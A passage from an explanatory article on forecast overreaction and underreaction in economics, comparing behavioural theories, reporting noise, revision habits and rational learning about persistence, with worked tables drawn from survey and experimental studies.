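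Long-run inflation forecasts present a similar problem. If shocks to trend inflation are permanent, the individual coefficient of −0.48 that Fisher and colleagues found would require a θ of 3, six times the value of about 0.5 that Bordalo and colleagues estimate across their series.

Diagnostic expectations can produce opposite errors at short and long horizons when a series tends to reverse. Suppose a shock should raise the growth forecast for next quarter by 1 point and lower the one for next year by 0.5, because booms tend to end in slumps. With θ = 0.5, forecasters overreact by half in both cases. They raise the first forecast by 1.5 points and lower the second by 0.75, so their near forecast is too high and their distant one too low.

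Bordalo and colleagues found that several of the survey series have this shape. When they allowed for it, they found overreaction even in forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates, where the standard regression had suggested underreaction. So some of the near-term underreaction in individual forecasts may come from treating a series with reversals as an AR(1) process.

### Overestimating persistence

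If forecasters believe that the persistence is p when it is really ρ, their excess response at horizon h is

pʰ − ρʰ

The mistake grows at first because forecasters apply the wrong persistence again for each extra period. It eventually shrinks because even they expect the shock to die out. The next table uses the earlier example, with a perceived persistence of 0.75 and a true persistence of 0.6. The difference is the forecaster's response minus the correct one, and the ratio is the forecaster's response divided by the correct one.

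| Periods ahead | Difference | Ratio | Error-revision coefficient | Coefficient in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.25 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.56 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.95 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 3.05 | −0.56 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.31 | −0.74 | −0.03 |

Whether overreaction grows with the horizon depends on whether researchers measure it as a ratio or a difference. Ten periods ahead, the forecaster responds about nine times as strongly as the news warrants, but the forecast is only 0.05 points too high. The ratio keeps rising because the correct response approaches zero faster than the forecaster's does. The difference is largest at three periods, and it matters more than the ratio to someone who has to plan around the forecast.

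The error-revision coefficient behaves like the ratio, because it compares errors with revisions that shrink as the horizon lengthens. Expressing errors and revisions in standard deviations, as Halperin and Mazlish did, makes the coefficient behave more like the difference. Two studies of the same forecasters could therefore disagree about whether overreaction grows between three and ten periods ahead. But under simple diagnostic expectations, overreaction doesn't grow on either measure, because the difference shrinks and the ratio stays the same.

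The survey evidence does not rule out the theory that forecasters overestimate persistence. Halperin and Mazlish found the strongest overreaction at six to ten years, and the theory can predict strong overreaction that far ahead. If annual persistence is 0.8 and forecasters believe it is 0.9, the amount by which they overestimate the remaining effect of news grows until the sixth year.

In the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, participants forecasting ten periods ahead overreacted far more than this mistake alone could explain.

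### Letting the latest value shift the long-run mean

Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people mistake part of the latest value for a change in the long-run mean. The correct forecast of an AR(1) process is a weighted average:

forecast = ρʰ × latest value + (1 − ρʰ) × long-run mean

Suppose the true mean is zero, but the forecaster believes it is w times the latest value. The excess response is then

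w(1 − ρʰ)

The excess keeps rising with the horizon because distant forecasts depend almost entirely on the long-run mean. In the first table, w is 0.375, so the excess approaches 0.375 points. The theory also predicts overreaction when ρ = 0, where the excess is w at every horizon.

The one-period results of the experiment fit this formula well. Dividing the excess response by 1 − ρ gives a weight w of 0.45 when the true persistence is zero, and between 0.53 and 0.63 when it is 0.2 to 0.8. A roughly constant weight therefore explains why overreaction was much stronger for the less persistent series.

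The theory derives w from the effort of using old information. The latest value comes to mind at once, so the forecaster takes it as a first guess of the long-run mean. Looking further back improves the guess but takes effort. How much effort is worthwhile depends on the forecast, since a 1-point error in the mean shifts the forecast by only 1 − ρʰ points. When predicting the next value of a persistent series, the forecaster may not look back at all, in which case w is 1 and the forecast repeats the latest value.

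Distant forecasts depend more on the mean, so people have more reason to look back, and w should fall as the horizon lengthens. This works against the rise in 1 − ρʰ. Which effect is larger depends on γ, a number that describes how steeply the cost of looking back rises as the forecaster's estimate of the mean becomes more precise. When people make the best trade-off between effort and accuracy, and do look back,

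w is proportional to (1 − ρʰ)^(−2/(1+γ))

Multiplying this by 1 − ρʰ gives an excess response proportional to (1 − ρʰ)^((γ−1)/(γ+1)). In the earlier example, the excess is 0.15 points one period ahead. Ten periods ahead, it is 0.11 if γ is 0.5, 0.15 if γ is 1, 0.20 if γ is 2 and 0.32 if γ is 10. A shifting mean therefore makes overreaction grow with the horizon only if γ is above 1, meaning that each further gain in precision takes more effort than the one before. When Afrouzi and colleagues estimated γ instead of assuming a value, the best fit was about 10.

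Afrouzi and colleagues tested the theory at longer horizons by estimating its parameters from one-period forecasts alone and then predicting the rest. Their published appendix gives the average squared gap between predicted and actual implied persistence. The square root of that average was below 0.05 for the theory at each of the four horizons (one, two, five and ten periods). For diagnostic expectations, it grew from 0.26 at one period to 0.55 at ten.

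The close fit at ten periods overstates how well the theory does, because taking the tenth root shrinks the differences between responses. Someone who keeps 30% of a deviation in a ten-period forecast has an implied persistence of 0.89, while someone who keeps 50% has an implied persistence of 0.93. The theory also predicts individual answers much worse than average responses. Its average squared error for ten-period forecasts was only 7% lower than that of diagnostic expectations.

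The theory has a more basic problem. If people misjudge only the long-run mean, telling them the mean should remove all the overreaction, but in the experiment most of it remained. Afrouzi and colleagues can reply that people may know the mean without using it, since showing a red line at the mean reduced overreaction much more. But this reply makes the theory harder to refute, because people's stated beliefs about the mean no longer show what they use when forecasting.

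### Imprecise memory

Afrouzi and colleagues describe a closely related theory by da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in which people remember only an imprecise summary of what they have seen. Because they cannot fully trust this summary, they sensibly give the latest observation more weight than someone with perfect memory would.

In a simple version, a person estimates the long-run mean by combining a remembered average with the latest value. If the latest value is typically twice as far from the mean as the remembered average is, its error variance is four times as large, and the best weight on it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Setting w = 0.2 in the earlier formula gives an excess response of 0.2 × (1 − ρʰ). A person with perfect memory would put no weight on the latest value when estimating the mean.

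In the imprecise-memory theory, people start with a vague impression of the past and adjust it towards the new value. They choose what to remember before they see that value. In the theory of Afrouzi and colleagues, people instead start with the new value and then decide how far back to look.

Participants in the experiment could see the past values on the screen, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain their overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute it to a limit on how much information people can actively use at once, even when they can see all of it. Professional forecasters can also look up old data, but may not do so for every forecast.

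Forgetting can have a similar effect if people learn the process by regression but give old observations less weight. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated that the weight would have to fall by about 6% a period, so an observation would lose half its influence in about 12 periods. This model matched one-period forecasts no better than diagnostic expectations did, with a typical gap of 0.26. At ten periods, its gap shrank to 0.15, while the gap for diagnostic expectations grew. A plausible reason is that recent values also influence the estimated long-run mean, which matters most in distant forecasts.

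### Exaggerating more when uncertainty remains

*Smooth Diagnostic Expectations* (Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo, 2024) modifies the theory of diagnostic expectations so that the horizon matters. For numerical forecasts, the standard version compares the new belief with an old one that has a different average but the same spread. The modified version keeps the old belief's original spread, which is usually wider because people knew less at the time.

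With this change, the exaggeration depends on how much uncertainty the news removes. People can't overestimate the probability of a recession if news makes it certain, but they can exaggerate it a lot if the news leaves them almost as uncertain as before. News usually resolves more of the uncertainty about next year than about the distant future, so people should exaggerate more in distant forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues cite work by d'Arienzo that uses a similar mechanism to explain why long-term interest rates fluctuate so much.

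If the old and new beliefs both follow a normal distribution, and r is the new variance divided by the old one, the strength θ is replaced by

effective strength = θr / [1 + θ(1 − r)]

This equals zero when the news removes all uncertainty (r = 0) and equals θ when it removes none (r = 1). The table applies the formula, with θ = 0.5, to a series with an annual persistence of 0.8.

| Years ahead | r | Effective strength | Points too high after a 1-point rise | Error-revision coefficient |
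|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.31 |

As in the surveys, the coefficient now becomes more negative at longer horizons, but most of the change occurs in the first few years. Overreaction measured in points is again largest at an intermediate horizon. The modified theory still predicts no bias when ρ = 0, because news then changes neither the average nor the spread of the correct belief.

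Bianchi and colleagues say their theory also explains overconfidence. The exaggeration that shifts the average of a belief also divides its variance by 1 + θ(1 − r), which makes the belief too narrow. In the example, forecasters understate the variance by about 16% one year ahead and 2% five years ahead. Overconfidence should therefore be strongest for near forecasts. Del Negro's comparison of stated uncertainty with actual errors suggests the opposite, although the estimates are imprecise.

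### What a switch from underreaction requires

All these mistakes cause overreaction or no bias at every horizon in an AR(1) process. To predict that underreaction becomes overreaction as the horizon lengthens, a theory must also include something that weakens the response to news, and the exaggeration must outweigh it only at longer horizons.

Researchers usually add noise to these theories. Suppose people see the latest news imprecisely and therefore give it only 75% of the weight it would deserve if they saw it clearly. The table shows the resulting average response on the day of the news as a percentage of the correct response. Annual persistence is 0.8, θ is 0.5 in both versions of diagnostic expectations, perceived persistence in the fourth column is 0.9, and w in the last column is 0.4.

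| Years ahead | Simple diagnostic expectations | Smooth diagnostic expectations | Overestimated persistence | Shifting long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113% | 82% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 113% | 97% | 84% | 83% |
| 2 | 113% | 104% | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | 113% | 110% | 135% | 137% |
| 10 | 113% | 112% | 244% | 324% |

Adding noise to simple diagnostic expectations doesn't make forecasts switch between overreaction and underreaction as the horizon changes. The average response is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the correct one at every horizon. More noise could turn this overreaction into underreaction, but it would do so at every horizon. The combination explains why average forecasts can underreact while individual forecasters overreact, as Bordalo and colleagues intended. It could explain a switch between horizons only if the noise or the strength of the bias changed with the horizon.

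The other theories predict a switch from underreaction to overreaction as the horizon lengthens, because the exaggeration grows relative to the correct response while the effect of noise stays the same. Angeletos and colleagues combine noise with overestimated persistence, and Afrouzi and colleagues add noise to the shifting mean in their published appendix. Bianchi and colleagues add noise to explain why people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues.

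All three switches in the example occur between one and five years ahead, roughly where Halperin and Mazlish found one. This is weak evidence for the theories, because a different amount of noise would move the switch. The theories differ most at very long horizons. There, smooth diagnostic expectations imply a response only 1.5 times the correct size, even without noise, while the other two theories imply responses many times the correct size.

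If forecasters correctly judge how noisy their information is, the noise makes only the consensus underreact. But the typical analyst in the study by Bouchaud and colleagues also underreacted individually. To explain that, a theory must also assume that people overestimate the noise or cling to their earlier forecasts.

In the shifting-mean theory, as in the signal-strength explanation, the number of years has no effect of its own when w is constant. The switch comes when the share of the news that should remain, ρʰ, falls to a certain level (55% in the example). Afrouzi and colleagues use this feature of their theory to make the testable prediction that overreaction should be about equal wherever ρʰ is equal. For example, a three-year forecast of a series with a persistence of 0.8 should have the same bias as a one-year forecast of one with a persistence of 0.51.

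## Can noise or reporting habits create the change of sign?

The theories above concern what forecasters believe, but surveys record only what they report. A reported forecast can contain noise, such as a hasty guess, a spreadsheet mistake or a mood that passes before the next survey. Noise makes forecasts less accurate without making anyone overreact or underreact to news. But it also lowers the error-revision coefficient, usually most at long horizons, so it could turn a positive coefficient negative by itself.

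### How noise enters the regression

Suppose a forecaster reports a figure that is 0.2 points too high by accident. The revision is then 0.2 points higher than the forecaster's information justifies, and the error is 0.2 points lower. The same accident therefore enters the two sides of the regression with opposite signs:

reported revision = revision without noise + current noise − previous noise

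reported error = error without noise − current noise

Let C be the covariance of errors and revisions without noise, R the variance of revisions without noise, and N the variance of the noise. If the noise is unrelated to the news and to the noise in the previous survey, then

coefficient = (C − N) / (R + 2N)

For forecasters who use their information correctly, C is zero, so any noise makes the coefficient negative.

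This distortion comes from noise that enters after the forecaster has weighed the evidence. Imprecise information does not cause it, because forecasters who weight an unreliable signal correctly still have individual coefficients of zero.

In an AR(1) process, C and R shrink in proportion to ρ²ʰ as the horizon h lengthens, but the noise need not shrink. Suppose the persistence ρ is 0.7, the shocks have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.05 at every horizon. Suppose also that forecasters leave out 20% of each piece of news and catch up one period later. Then C = 0.2 × 0.8 × ρ²ʰ, and R = (0.8² + (0.2 × 0.7)²) × ρ²ʰ.

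| Periods ahead | C | R | Coefficient without noise | Coefficient with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.323 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.158 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.24 | −0.48 |

The forecasters underreact by 20% at every horizon, but the last column would usually be interpreted as slight underreaction one period ahead and strong overreaction four periods ahead. At very long horizons, revisions are almost entirely noise, so the coefficient approaches −0.5 regardless of how people respond to news.

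The noise in this example would be hard to notice because it makes up only about 5% of the average squared error one period ahead and less than 3% four periods ahead. Short-lived noise lowers the coefficient more, because noise that stays in the forecast from one survey to the next does not produce a revision. If 80% of the noise remained at the next survey, the four-period coefficient would be about −0.01 instead of −0.30.

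### How much noise analysts' forecasts contain

In the published version of their study (2024), de Silva and Thesmar report that noise in analysts' forecasts of company earnings increases with the horizon. They conclude that this increase reverses the sign of the coefficient at longer horizons "independently of over-/underreaction".

In the 2021 version, de Silva and Thesmar measured the noise using the median forecasts of annual earnings per share that analysts issued after each annual announcement between 1990 and 2020. They trained statistical models to predict the same earnings from accounting data and share prices. One year ahead, the analysts' average squared error was 11% of average squared earnings, compared with about 16% for the best statistical model. Three years ahead, the analysts' figure was 42%, compared with 25% for the best model.

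To explain the reversal, they split the analysts' forecasts into a part that public data predict and a remainder. Bias is the gap between the predicted part and the earnings that the same data predict. The part of the remainder that moves with the unexpected part of earnings reflects the analysts' additional information, and the rest counts as noise. The analysts' squared error minus the statistical model's equals bias plus noise minus the advantage from this additional information. The table gives averages over seven statistical methods, as percentages of the average squared ratio of earnings to share price.

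| Years ahead | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |

The three-year figures come from a much smaller group of firms, which tend to be larger, older and more profitable. But bias and noise also increased with the horizon among firms that had forecasts at all three horizons. It is less clear how the information advantage changes with the horizon, because it looks flat in this table but the published version reports that it decays rapidly.

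Most theories of forecasting do not predict this increase in noise. A forecaster who knows the long-run mean should move towards it as the horizon lengthens, making distant forecasts less noisy. De Silva and Thesmar propose that analysts mix the correct forecast with a noisy default figure, and rely more on the default when the outcome is harder to predict. They estimate that analysts give the default a weight of 5% one year ahead, 15% two years ahead and 22% three years ahead. The default also gives too much weight to current earnings, so relying on it could add genuine overreaction to distant forecasts, in addition to the noise.

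Their method can also count overreaction as noise. Suppose an analyst has private information that justifies raising a forecast by 1 cent, but raises it by 1.5 cents. The method assumes that analysts use private information correctly, so it classifies part of the exaggeration as noise. If analysts always exaggerated private information by half, the estimated noise would equal 75% of the true information advantage even if the forecasts contained no noise.

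When De Silva and Thesmar relaxed this assumption, they found that analysts gave private information roughly the right weight at short horizons but too much at long ones. Noise still increased with the horizon, though less steeply. This version also requires strong assumptions, including that the number of analysts who follow a firm is unrelated to their private information. There is therefore good evidence that noise could distort the coefficient for distant earnings forecasts, but it does not show that the overreaction is imaginary.

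### Following the same forecasters over time

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, measure noise without a statistical forecast of the outcome. Two people's inflation forecasts may differ because one always responds more strongly to oil prices, or because one made a careless guess. We can't tell which from a single survey, but over many surveys only the first kind of difference follows a pattern.

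In the simplest version of their method, they regress each person's forecasts on the consensus and treat the unexplained part as noise. A more general version allows several common influences on forecasts, to which people may respond differently. As a check, they tested whether the estimated noise predicted actual inflation. It did for only about 2–5% of forecasters, roughly what chance would produce.

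They applied the method to inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. With one common influence, the standard deviation of the noise was 1.10 percentage points for the current quarter, 0.97 two quarters ahead and 1.08 four quarters ahead. The noise was large but did not increase with the horizon over the first year.

Juodis and Kučinskas then asked how much reporting error it would take to produce the negative individual coefficients if forecasters used their information correctly. The last two columns are standard deviations in percentage points.

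| Quarters ahead | Individual coefficient | Reporting error needed | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

They consider the overreaction robust because reporting error would have to make up most of the estimated noise to explain it. Some of that noise surely comes from imprecise private signals. The last row is weaker evidence against noise as a full explanation than it appears. Its estimate is low mainly because the statistical procedure selected more common influences at that horizon. With only one, the estimate would be 1.02.

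Another of their results weakens the evidence for overreaction. When they fitted a noisy-information model to the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, they had to attribute about half of the noise variance to reporting error to make the model consistent. If that error does not carry over between surveys, it alone produces a coefficient of about −0.25, so most of the −0.34 in the second row could be an artefact.

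However, noise did not create a change of sign within the year. The individual coefficient stayed close to −0.34, and the consensus coefficient rose from 0.39 for the current quarter to 1.15 three quarters ahead. The sign changes in the worked example because revisions shrink as the horizon lengthens, but in these forecasts the standard deviation of revisions was about the same for the current quarter (1.56 points) as for three quarters ahead (1.58).

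### Does disagreement reveal the noise?

Halperin and Mazlish considered whether noise could explain their results. They reasoned that if distant forecasts were noisier, forecasters would disagree more about the distant future. In their data, disagreement typically rose slightly between the current year and the next, then fell. The average squared error was also not noticeably larger for forecasts six to ten years ahead than for the current year. They conclude that their forecasts differ from the earnings forecasts that de Silva and Thesmar studied, where disagreement increases with the horizon.

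This reply is weaker than it seems, because noise can reverse the sign without increasing at longer horizons. In the worked example, noise is the same at every horizon. Even if its variance fell from 0.05 one period ahead to 0.02 at longer horizons, the four-period coefficient would still be −0.14. Average squared errors don't help much either, because unforeseeable shocks make up nearly all of them.

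Disagreement also leaves out most of the noise that remains in a consensus forecast, because forecasters share that noise. Shared noise, such as a mistake in an official projection they all rely on, moves every forecast by the same amount, so it does not make forecasters disagree.

Suppose the survey in the worked example has 20 participants. If their noise is independent, their forecasts differ, but averaging reduces the variance of the noise from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the consensus coefficient four periods ahead is +0.16, which has the right sign. If they all share the same noise, their forecasts agree perfectly, but averaging removes none of the noise, and the coefficient is −0.30, which has the wrong sign.

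De Silva and Thesmar provide some evidence on shared noise by comparing firms that have few analysts with firms that have many. They estimate that moving from one analyst to an unlimited number would reduce noise from 1.8% to 0.4% of average squared earnings one year ahead, and from 6.5% to 3.2% three years ahead. About a fifth of the noise therefore seems to be shared at one year and about half at three. These shares are rough because firms with many analysts also differ in other ways. There is no comparable estimate for long-run forecasts of growth or inflation, and the method of Juodis and Kučinskas cannot produce one because it treats a shared mood as a common influence instead of noise.

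The relative size of Halperin and Mazlish's two coefficients is a better test than disagreement. Suppose news carries almost no information about average growth six to ten years ahead, so the correct forecast is nearly constant and all movement in the consensus is noise. If the noise in one survey is unrelated to the noise in the next, revisions vary about 1.4 times as much as the forecasts themselves. Measured in standard deviations, the coefficient on revisions should then be about 1.4 times as large as the over-extremity coefficient. In Halperin and Mazlish's results, it was only about half as large (−0.21 against −0.44).

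Temporary noise therefore cannot explain their long-run results. Noise could match the ratio only if nearly nine tenths of it remained from one survey to the next. With two surveys a year, about half of it would then remain after almost three years. A shared mood might last that long. But if a run of good growth figures started the mood, most economists would call it overreaction, and the two coefficients cannot show what started it.

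At intermediate horizons, a modest amount of temporary noise could account for the apparent overreaction to news, but not for most of the over-extremity. If all the noise in the worked example is shared, Halperin and Mazlish's regression would give standardised coefficients of −0.09 for revisions and −0.04 for over-extremity four periods ahead. Between two and five years ahead, they found −0.06 to −0.10 for revisions and −0.13 to −0.17 for over-extremity.

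### Tiny revisions and old forecasts

Even without noise, estimates of the error-revision coefficient become imprecise at long horizons, because revisions are tiny relative to errors. In the worked example without noise, the true coefficient is 0.24 at every horizon. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 one period ahead, 0.70 four periods ahead and 6.1 ten periods ahead.

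Noise hides this problem because it makes revisions larger. With noise, the standard error at ten periods falls to about 0.45, but the coefficient is −0.50. The estimate is more precise only because it measures the noise instead of the response to news.

The coefficient also depends on the forecaster's previous forecast. Suppose two people make the same error, forecasting 2.0% growth when the evidence supports 1.8%. The one who has just raised the forecast from 1.0% appears to have overreacted, while the one who has just lowered it from 3.0% appears to have underreacted.

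Implied persistence and the shock-by-shock method compare forecasts with observed outcomes or shocks rather than with earlier forecasts, so they do not depend on old forecasts. Noise unrelated to the latest observation makes these measures less precise but does not bias them. In the worked example, regressing errors on the latest observation gives slopes of +0.07 one period ahead and +0.02 four periods ahead, which correctly indicate underreaction at both horizons. Noise in people's answers therefore cannot explain the high implied persistence that Afrouzi and colleagues found in their experiments.

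### Keeping the annual total unchanged

Some patterns in reported forecasts come from habits rather than random noise. The Survey of Professional Forecasters requires each person's quarterly figures to be consistent with their figure for the current year. A forecaster who wants to keep the annual figure unchanged must therefore offset any change in one quarter with changes in others.

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% in every quarter, and growth in the first quarter turns out to be 3%. If the first quarter's growth doesn't help predict growth in later quarters, the forecaster should leave those forecasts at 2% and raise the average for the year to 2.25%. If the forecaster instead keeps the annual average at 2%, the forecasts for the remaining quarters have to fall to 1.67%. The revision to each is −0.33 points and the average error is +0.33, so the coefficient is −1. The forecaster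 appears to have overreacted, even though the mistake was not revising the annual forecast.

Bürgi and Ortiz (2022), in *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, looked for such offsetting in forecasts of several economic variables. When forecasters raised their figure for the current quarter by 1 point, they lowered the one for three quarters ahead by about 0.02 points, holding constant their revisions to the two quarters in between. The effect is small but statistically significant. Forecasters also raised their figure for the current quarter and lowered the one for three quarters ahead when statistical agencies revised past GDP growth upwards.

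They then built a model in which forecasters use information correctly but do not always update. They estimate that in any quarter a forecaster has a 93% chance of updating the quarterly figures and a 61% chance of updating the annual outlook. The table compares the model's individual coefficients for GDP growth with those in the survey.

| Quarters ahead | Model | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
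| 1 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| 2 | −0.43 | −0.30 |

In the model, the habit of keeping annual totals consistent makes the coefficient change sign as the horizon lengthens, although the positive coefficient is small and imprecise. The coefficient doesn't change sign in the survey, and the model doesn't reproduce the overreaction for the current quarter. When Bürgi and Ortiz added diagnostic expectations, they found that the reporting habit explained between 40% and 80% of the overreaction, depending on how they measured it.

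In a later version of the paper, *Overreaction through Anchoring*, Bürgi and Ortiz report that individuals overreact in their quarterly forecasts but not in their annual ones. In the published article (2026), they question whether quarterly overreaction proves that forecasters give too much weight to all new information.

This habit cannot explain overreaction several years ahead, because the offsetting occurs between quarters of the same year. It may lead researchers to overstate overreaction in quarterly forecasts. Correcting for it would lower estimates of near-term overreaction and widen the gap between near and distant forecasts.

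### Revising only occasionally

Forecasters may also leave a figure unchanged after they have changed their minds. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* explains that revising a forecast can mean updating a model and justifying the change to supervisors or clients, and that frequent revisions can look indecisive.

Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, studied monthly forecasts of US inflation for the current calendar year. About 100 forecasters a year gave these forecasts to Bloomberg, a financial data company, between 2010 and 2019. In an average month, only about 43% of forecasters changed their forecast, and those who did moved it by about 0.25 percentage points. Forecasters revised less often as the end of the year approached, although new inflation data arrived every month.

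If forecasters revised at random, 57% of forecasts would be out of date each month, and the sticky-information formula would give a monthly consensus coefficient of about 1.3. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Baley and Turén found that forecasters were more likely to revise when their forecast was far from the consensus or from a simple statistical prediction.

The effect also depends on the time between surveys. At the same monthly rate, 19% of forecasters would not have revised after three months, and only about 4% after six. The formula gives coefficients of 0.23 for quarterly surveys and 0.04 for half-yearly ones. If old forecasts caused the near-term underreaction that Halperin and Mazlish found, it should be weaker in half-yearly data, but they found the same pattern when they used only half-yearly surveys. Old forecasts are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless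 the economists in their survey revise much less often than those in Bloomberg's.

As in the sticky-information theory, individuals who catch up completely when they revise still have a coefficient of zero.

### Reporting with an audience in mind

Bloomberg's users can see each forecaster's latest figure and the consensus at any time, so forecasters may care how their figure compares with other people's. In Baley and Turén's model, they dislike being wrong, dislike revising, and also care about their distance from the consensus. Without the cost of revising, the best forecast to report is

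report = (own belief + r × consensus) / (1 + r)

If r is positive, forecasters stay closer to the consensus than their beliefs justify. If it is negative, they exaggerate their differences from it.

Suppose someone's earlier forecast equals the consensus, the consensus doesn't change, and private news justifies an increase of 1 point. With r = 0.43, the forecaster reports an increase of 0.7 points, so the average error is 0.3 and the coefficient is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With r = −0.23, the forecaster reports an increase of 1.3 points, and the coefficient is −0.23. In this simple case the coefficient equals r, so it measures the incentive and doesn't show how well the forecaster uses evidence.

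A forecaster with correct beliefs about both the near and distant future could still appear to underreact in near-term forecasts and overreact in long-term ones. This would happen if forecasters wanted to stay close to the consensus when results were due soon, and to stand out when nobody could check their forecasts for years. Ham and colleagues describe roughly these incentives among stock analysts.

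Baley and Turén's evidence covers only the current year and suggests that r is positive there. When forecasters revised, their new figures were closer to the consensus. In the full model, which has a moving consensus and a penalty for revising, forecasters whose beliefs follow the rules of probability can also appear to overreact. In both the model and the Bloomberg data, the coefficient on revisions is negative when the regression also includes the forecaster's distance from the consensus. The abstract of a later version of *Lumpy forecasts* describes using the model to "cleanse" the reported figures and recover the beliefs behind them. The recovered beliefs are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about why people revise.

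People who use published forecasts can correct an error the same way whether it comes from beliefs or incentives, but knowing the source helps them predict when the error will change. If forecasters exaggerate to attract attention, they should overreact less when they are anonymous or paid for accuracy. But the participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments had no audience and earned more for accurate answers, and they still overreacted more at longer horizons.

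## Could a rational forecaster or an algorithm show the same pattern?

Predictable errors can arise without faulty reasoning, even when noise and reporting habits play no part. The rational benchmark assumes that forecasters know the process they are forecasting, but actual forecasters have to estimate it from limited data. A researcher looking back decades later may therefore find a pattern in their errors that nobody could have seen at the time.

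### Averaging over what the persistence might be

Suppose a series is an AR(1) process with a persistence of 0.8, but a forecaster thinks the persistence is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal odds. If the series rises 1 point above its mean, the forecaster's best forecast for h periods later is above the mean by the average of 0.5ʰ and 0.9ʰ. The last column of the table gives the error-revision coefficient for a series that starts at its mean.

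| Periods ahead | If persistence is 0.5 | If persistence is 0.9 | Forecast | Correct response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.39 |

The forecaster underreacts for five periods and overreacts from the sixth, without any mistake in reasoning. At ten periods, the forecast depends almost entirely on the possibility that persistence is 0.9, because a shock with a persistence of 0.5 would have almost vanished by then. A forecaster certain that persistence was 0.7, the average of the two values, would predict only 0.03 points. The pattern remains even if the forecaster also considers the true value, 0.8. If they give it a 10% chance and split the rest equally between 0.5 and 0.9, the one-period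 forecast becomes 0.71 and the ten-period forecast stays at about 0.17.

Flynn and colleagues show that uncertainty about persistence necessarily makes forecasts more persistent and causes overreaction at long horizons. In the example, the implied persistence rises from 0.70 at a one-period horizon to 0.84 at ten periods. They use the result to explain several puzzles in asset prices, including why long-term interest rates respond too strongly to short-term ones.

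Uncertainty about persistence by itself supports only the weaker claim that overreaction increases with the horizon. A forecaster who thinks persistence is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, when it is 0.8, makes a correct one-period forecast. But after a one-point shock, the ten-period forecast is 0.19 points instead of 0.11. To underreact at short horizons, the forecaster must also underestimate persistence on average.

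The horizon at which forecasts switch from underreaction to overreaction depends on the true persistence. In the example with 0.5 and 0.9, overreaction would begin at the third period if the true value were 0.75, and at the thirteenth if it were 0.85. The forecaster would underreact at every horizon if the true value were 0.9, and overreact at every horizon if it were 0.5.

### Errors that only hindsight reveals

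Only someone who knows the true persistence could predict these errors. If the forecaster's odds are right, half of all such series have a persistence of 0.5 and half have 0.9. The one-period response is 0.2 too high for the first half and 0.2 too low for the second, so the errors cancel, as they also do at ten periods.

This makes it harder to explain Halperin and Mazlish's results, which come from pooled data on four variables in 89 countries. If forecasters' uncertainty matched how much those series actually differ, pooling should remove most of the pattern. Forecasters must instead have misjudged many of the series in the same way, by underestimating their average persistence and overestimating the chance of very high persistence. That is possible, because the series all cover the same few decades.

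Uncertainty about persistence also does not explain all overreaction, because participants in Duffy and colleagues' experiment overreacted even though they knew the exact persistence of the series.

### Why learning can take decades

Forecasters should learn the persistence of a simple AR(1) process fairly quickly. With 100 observations of a series whose persistence is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06. Learning is much slower if a series has both a permanent and a temporary part. A temporary shock with a persistence of 0.95 a quarter looks almost permanent after three months, because 95% of it remains. Only 13% remains after ten years, but seventy years of data contain only seven separate ten-year periods in which to observe the difference.

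*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applies this idea to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Its imaginary forecaster knows that the rate has a permanent and a temporary part, but does not know how persistent the temporary part is or what share of the shocks is permanent. The forecaster starts with rough beliefs in 1951 and updates them correctly as the actual data arrive.

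Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced professional forecasters' errors and the behaviour of bond yields. Under these beliefs, the temporary part has a persistence of about 0.76 a quarter, and permanent shocks account for only about 9% of the variance of shocks. They argue that these beliefs were reasonable in 1951, because the United States had mostly been on a gold or silver standard and interest rates had been stable for long periods. Rates then rose until the early 1980s and fell for most of the following decades, on an unprecedented scale.

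The table compares the consensus coefficients in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those of the imaginary forecaster. In the last column, the forecaster instead starts with very vague beliefs.

| Quarters ahead | Survey | Chosen initial beliefs | Vague initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

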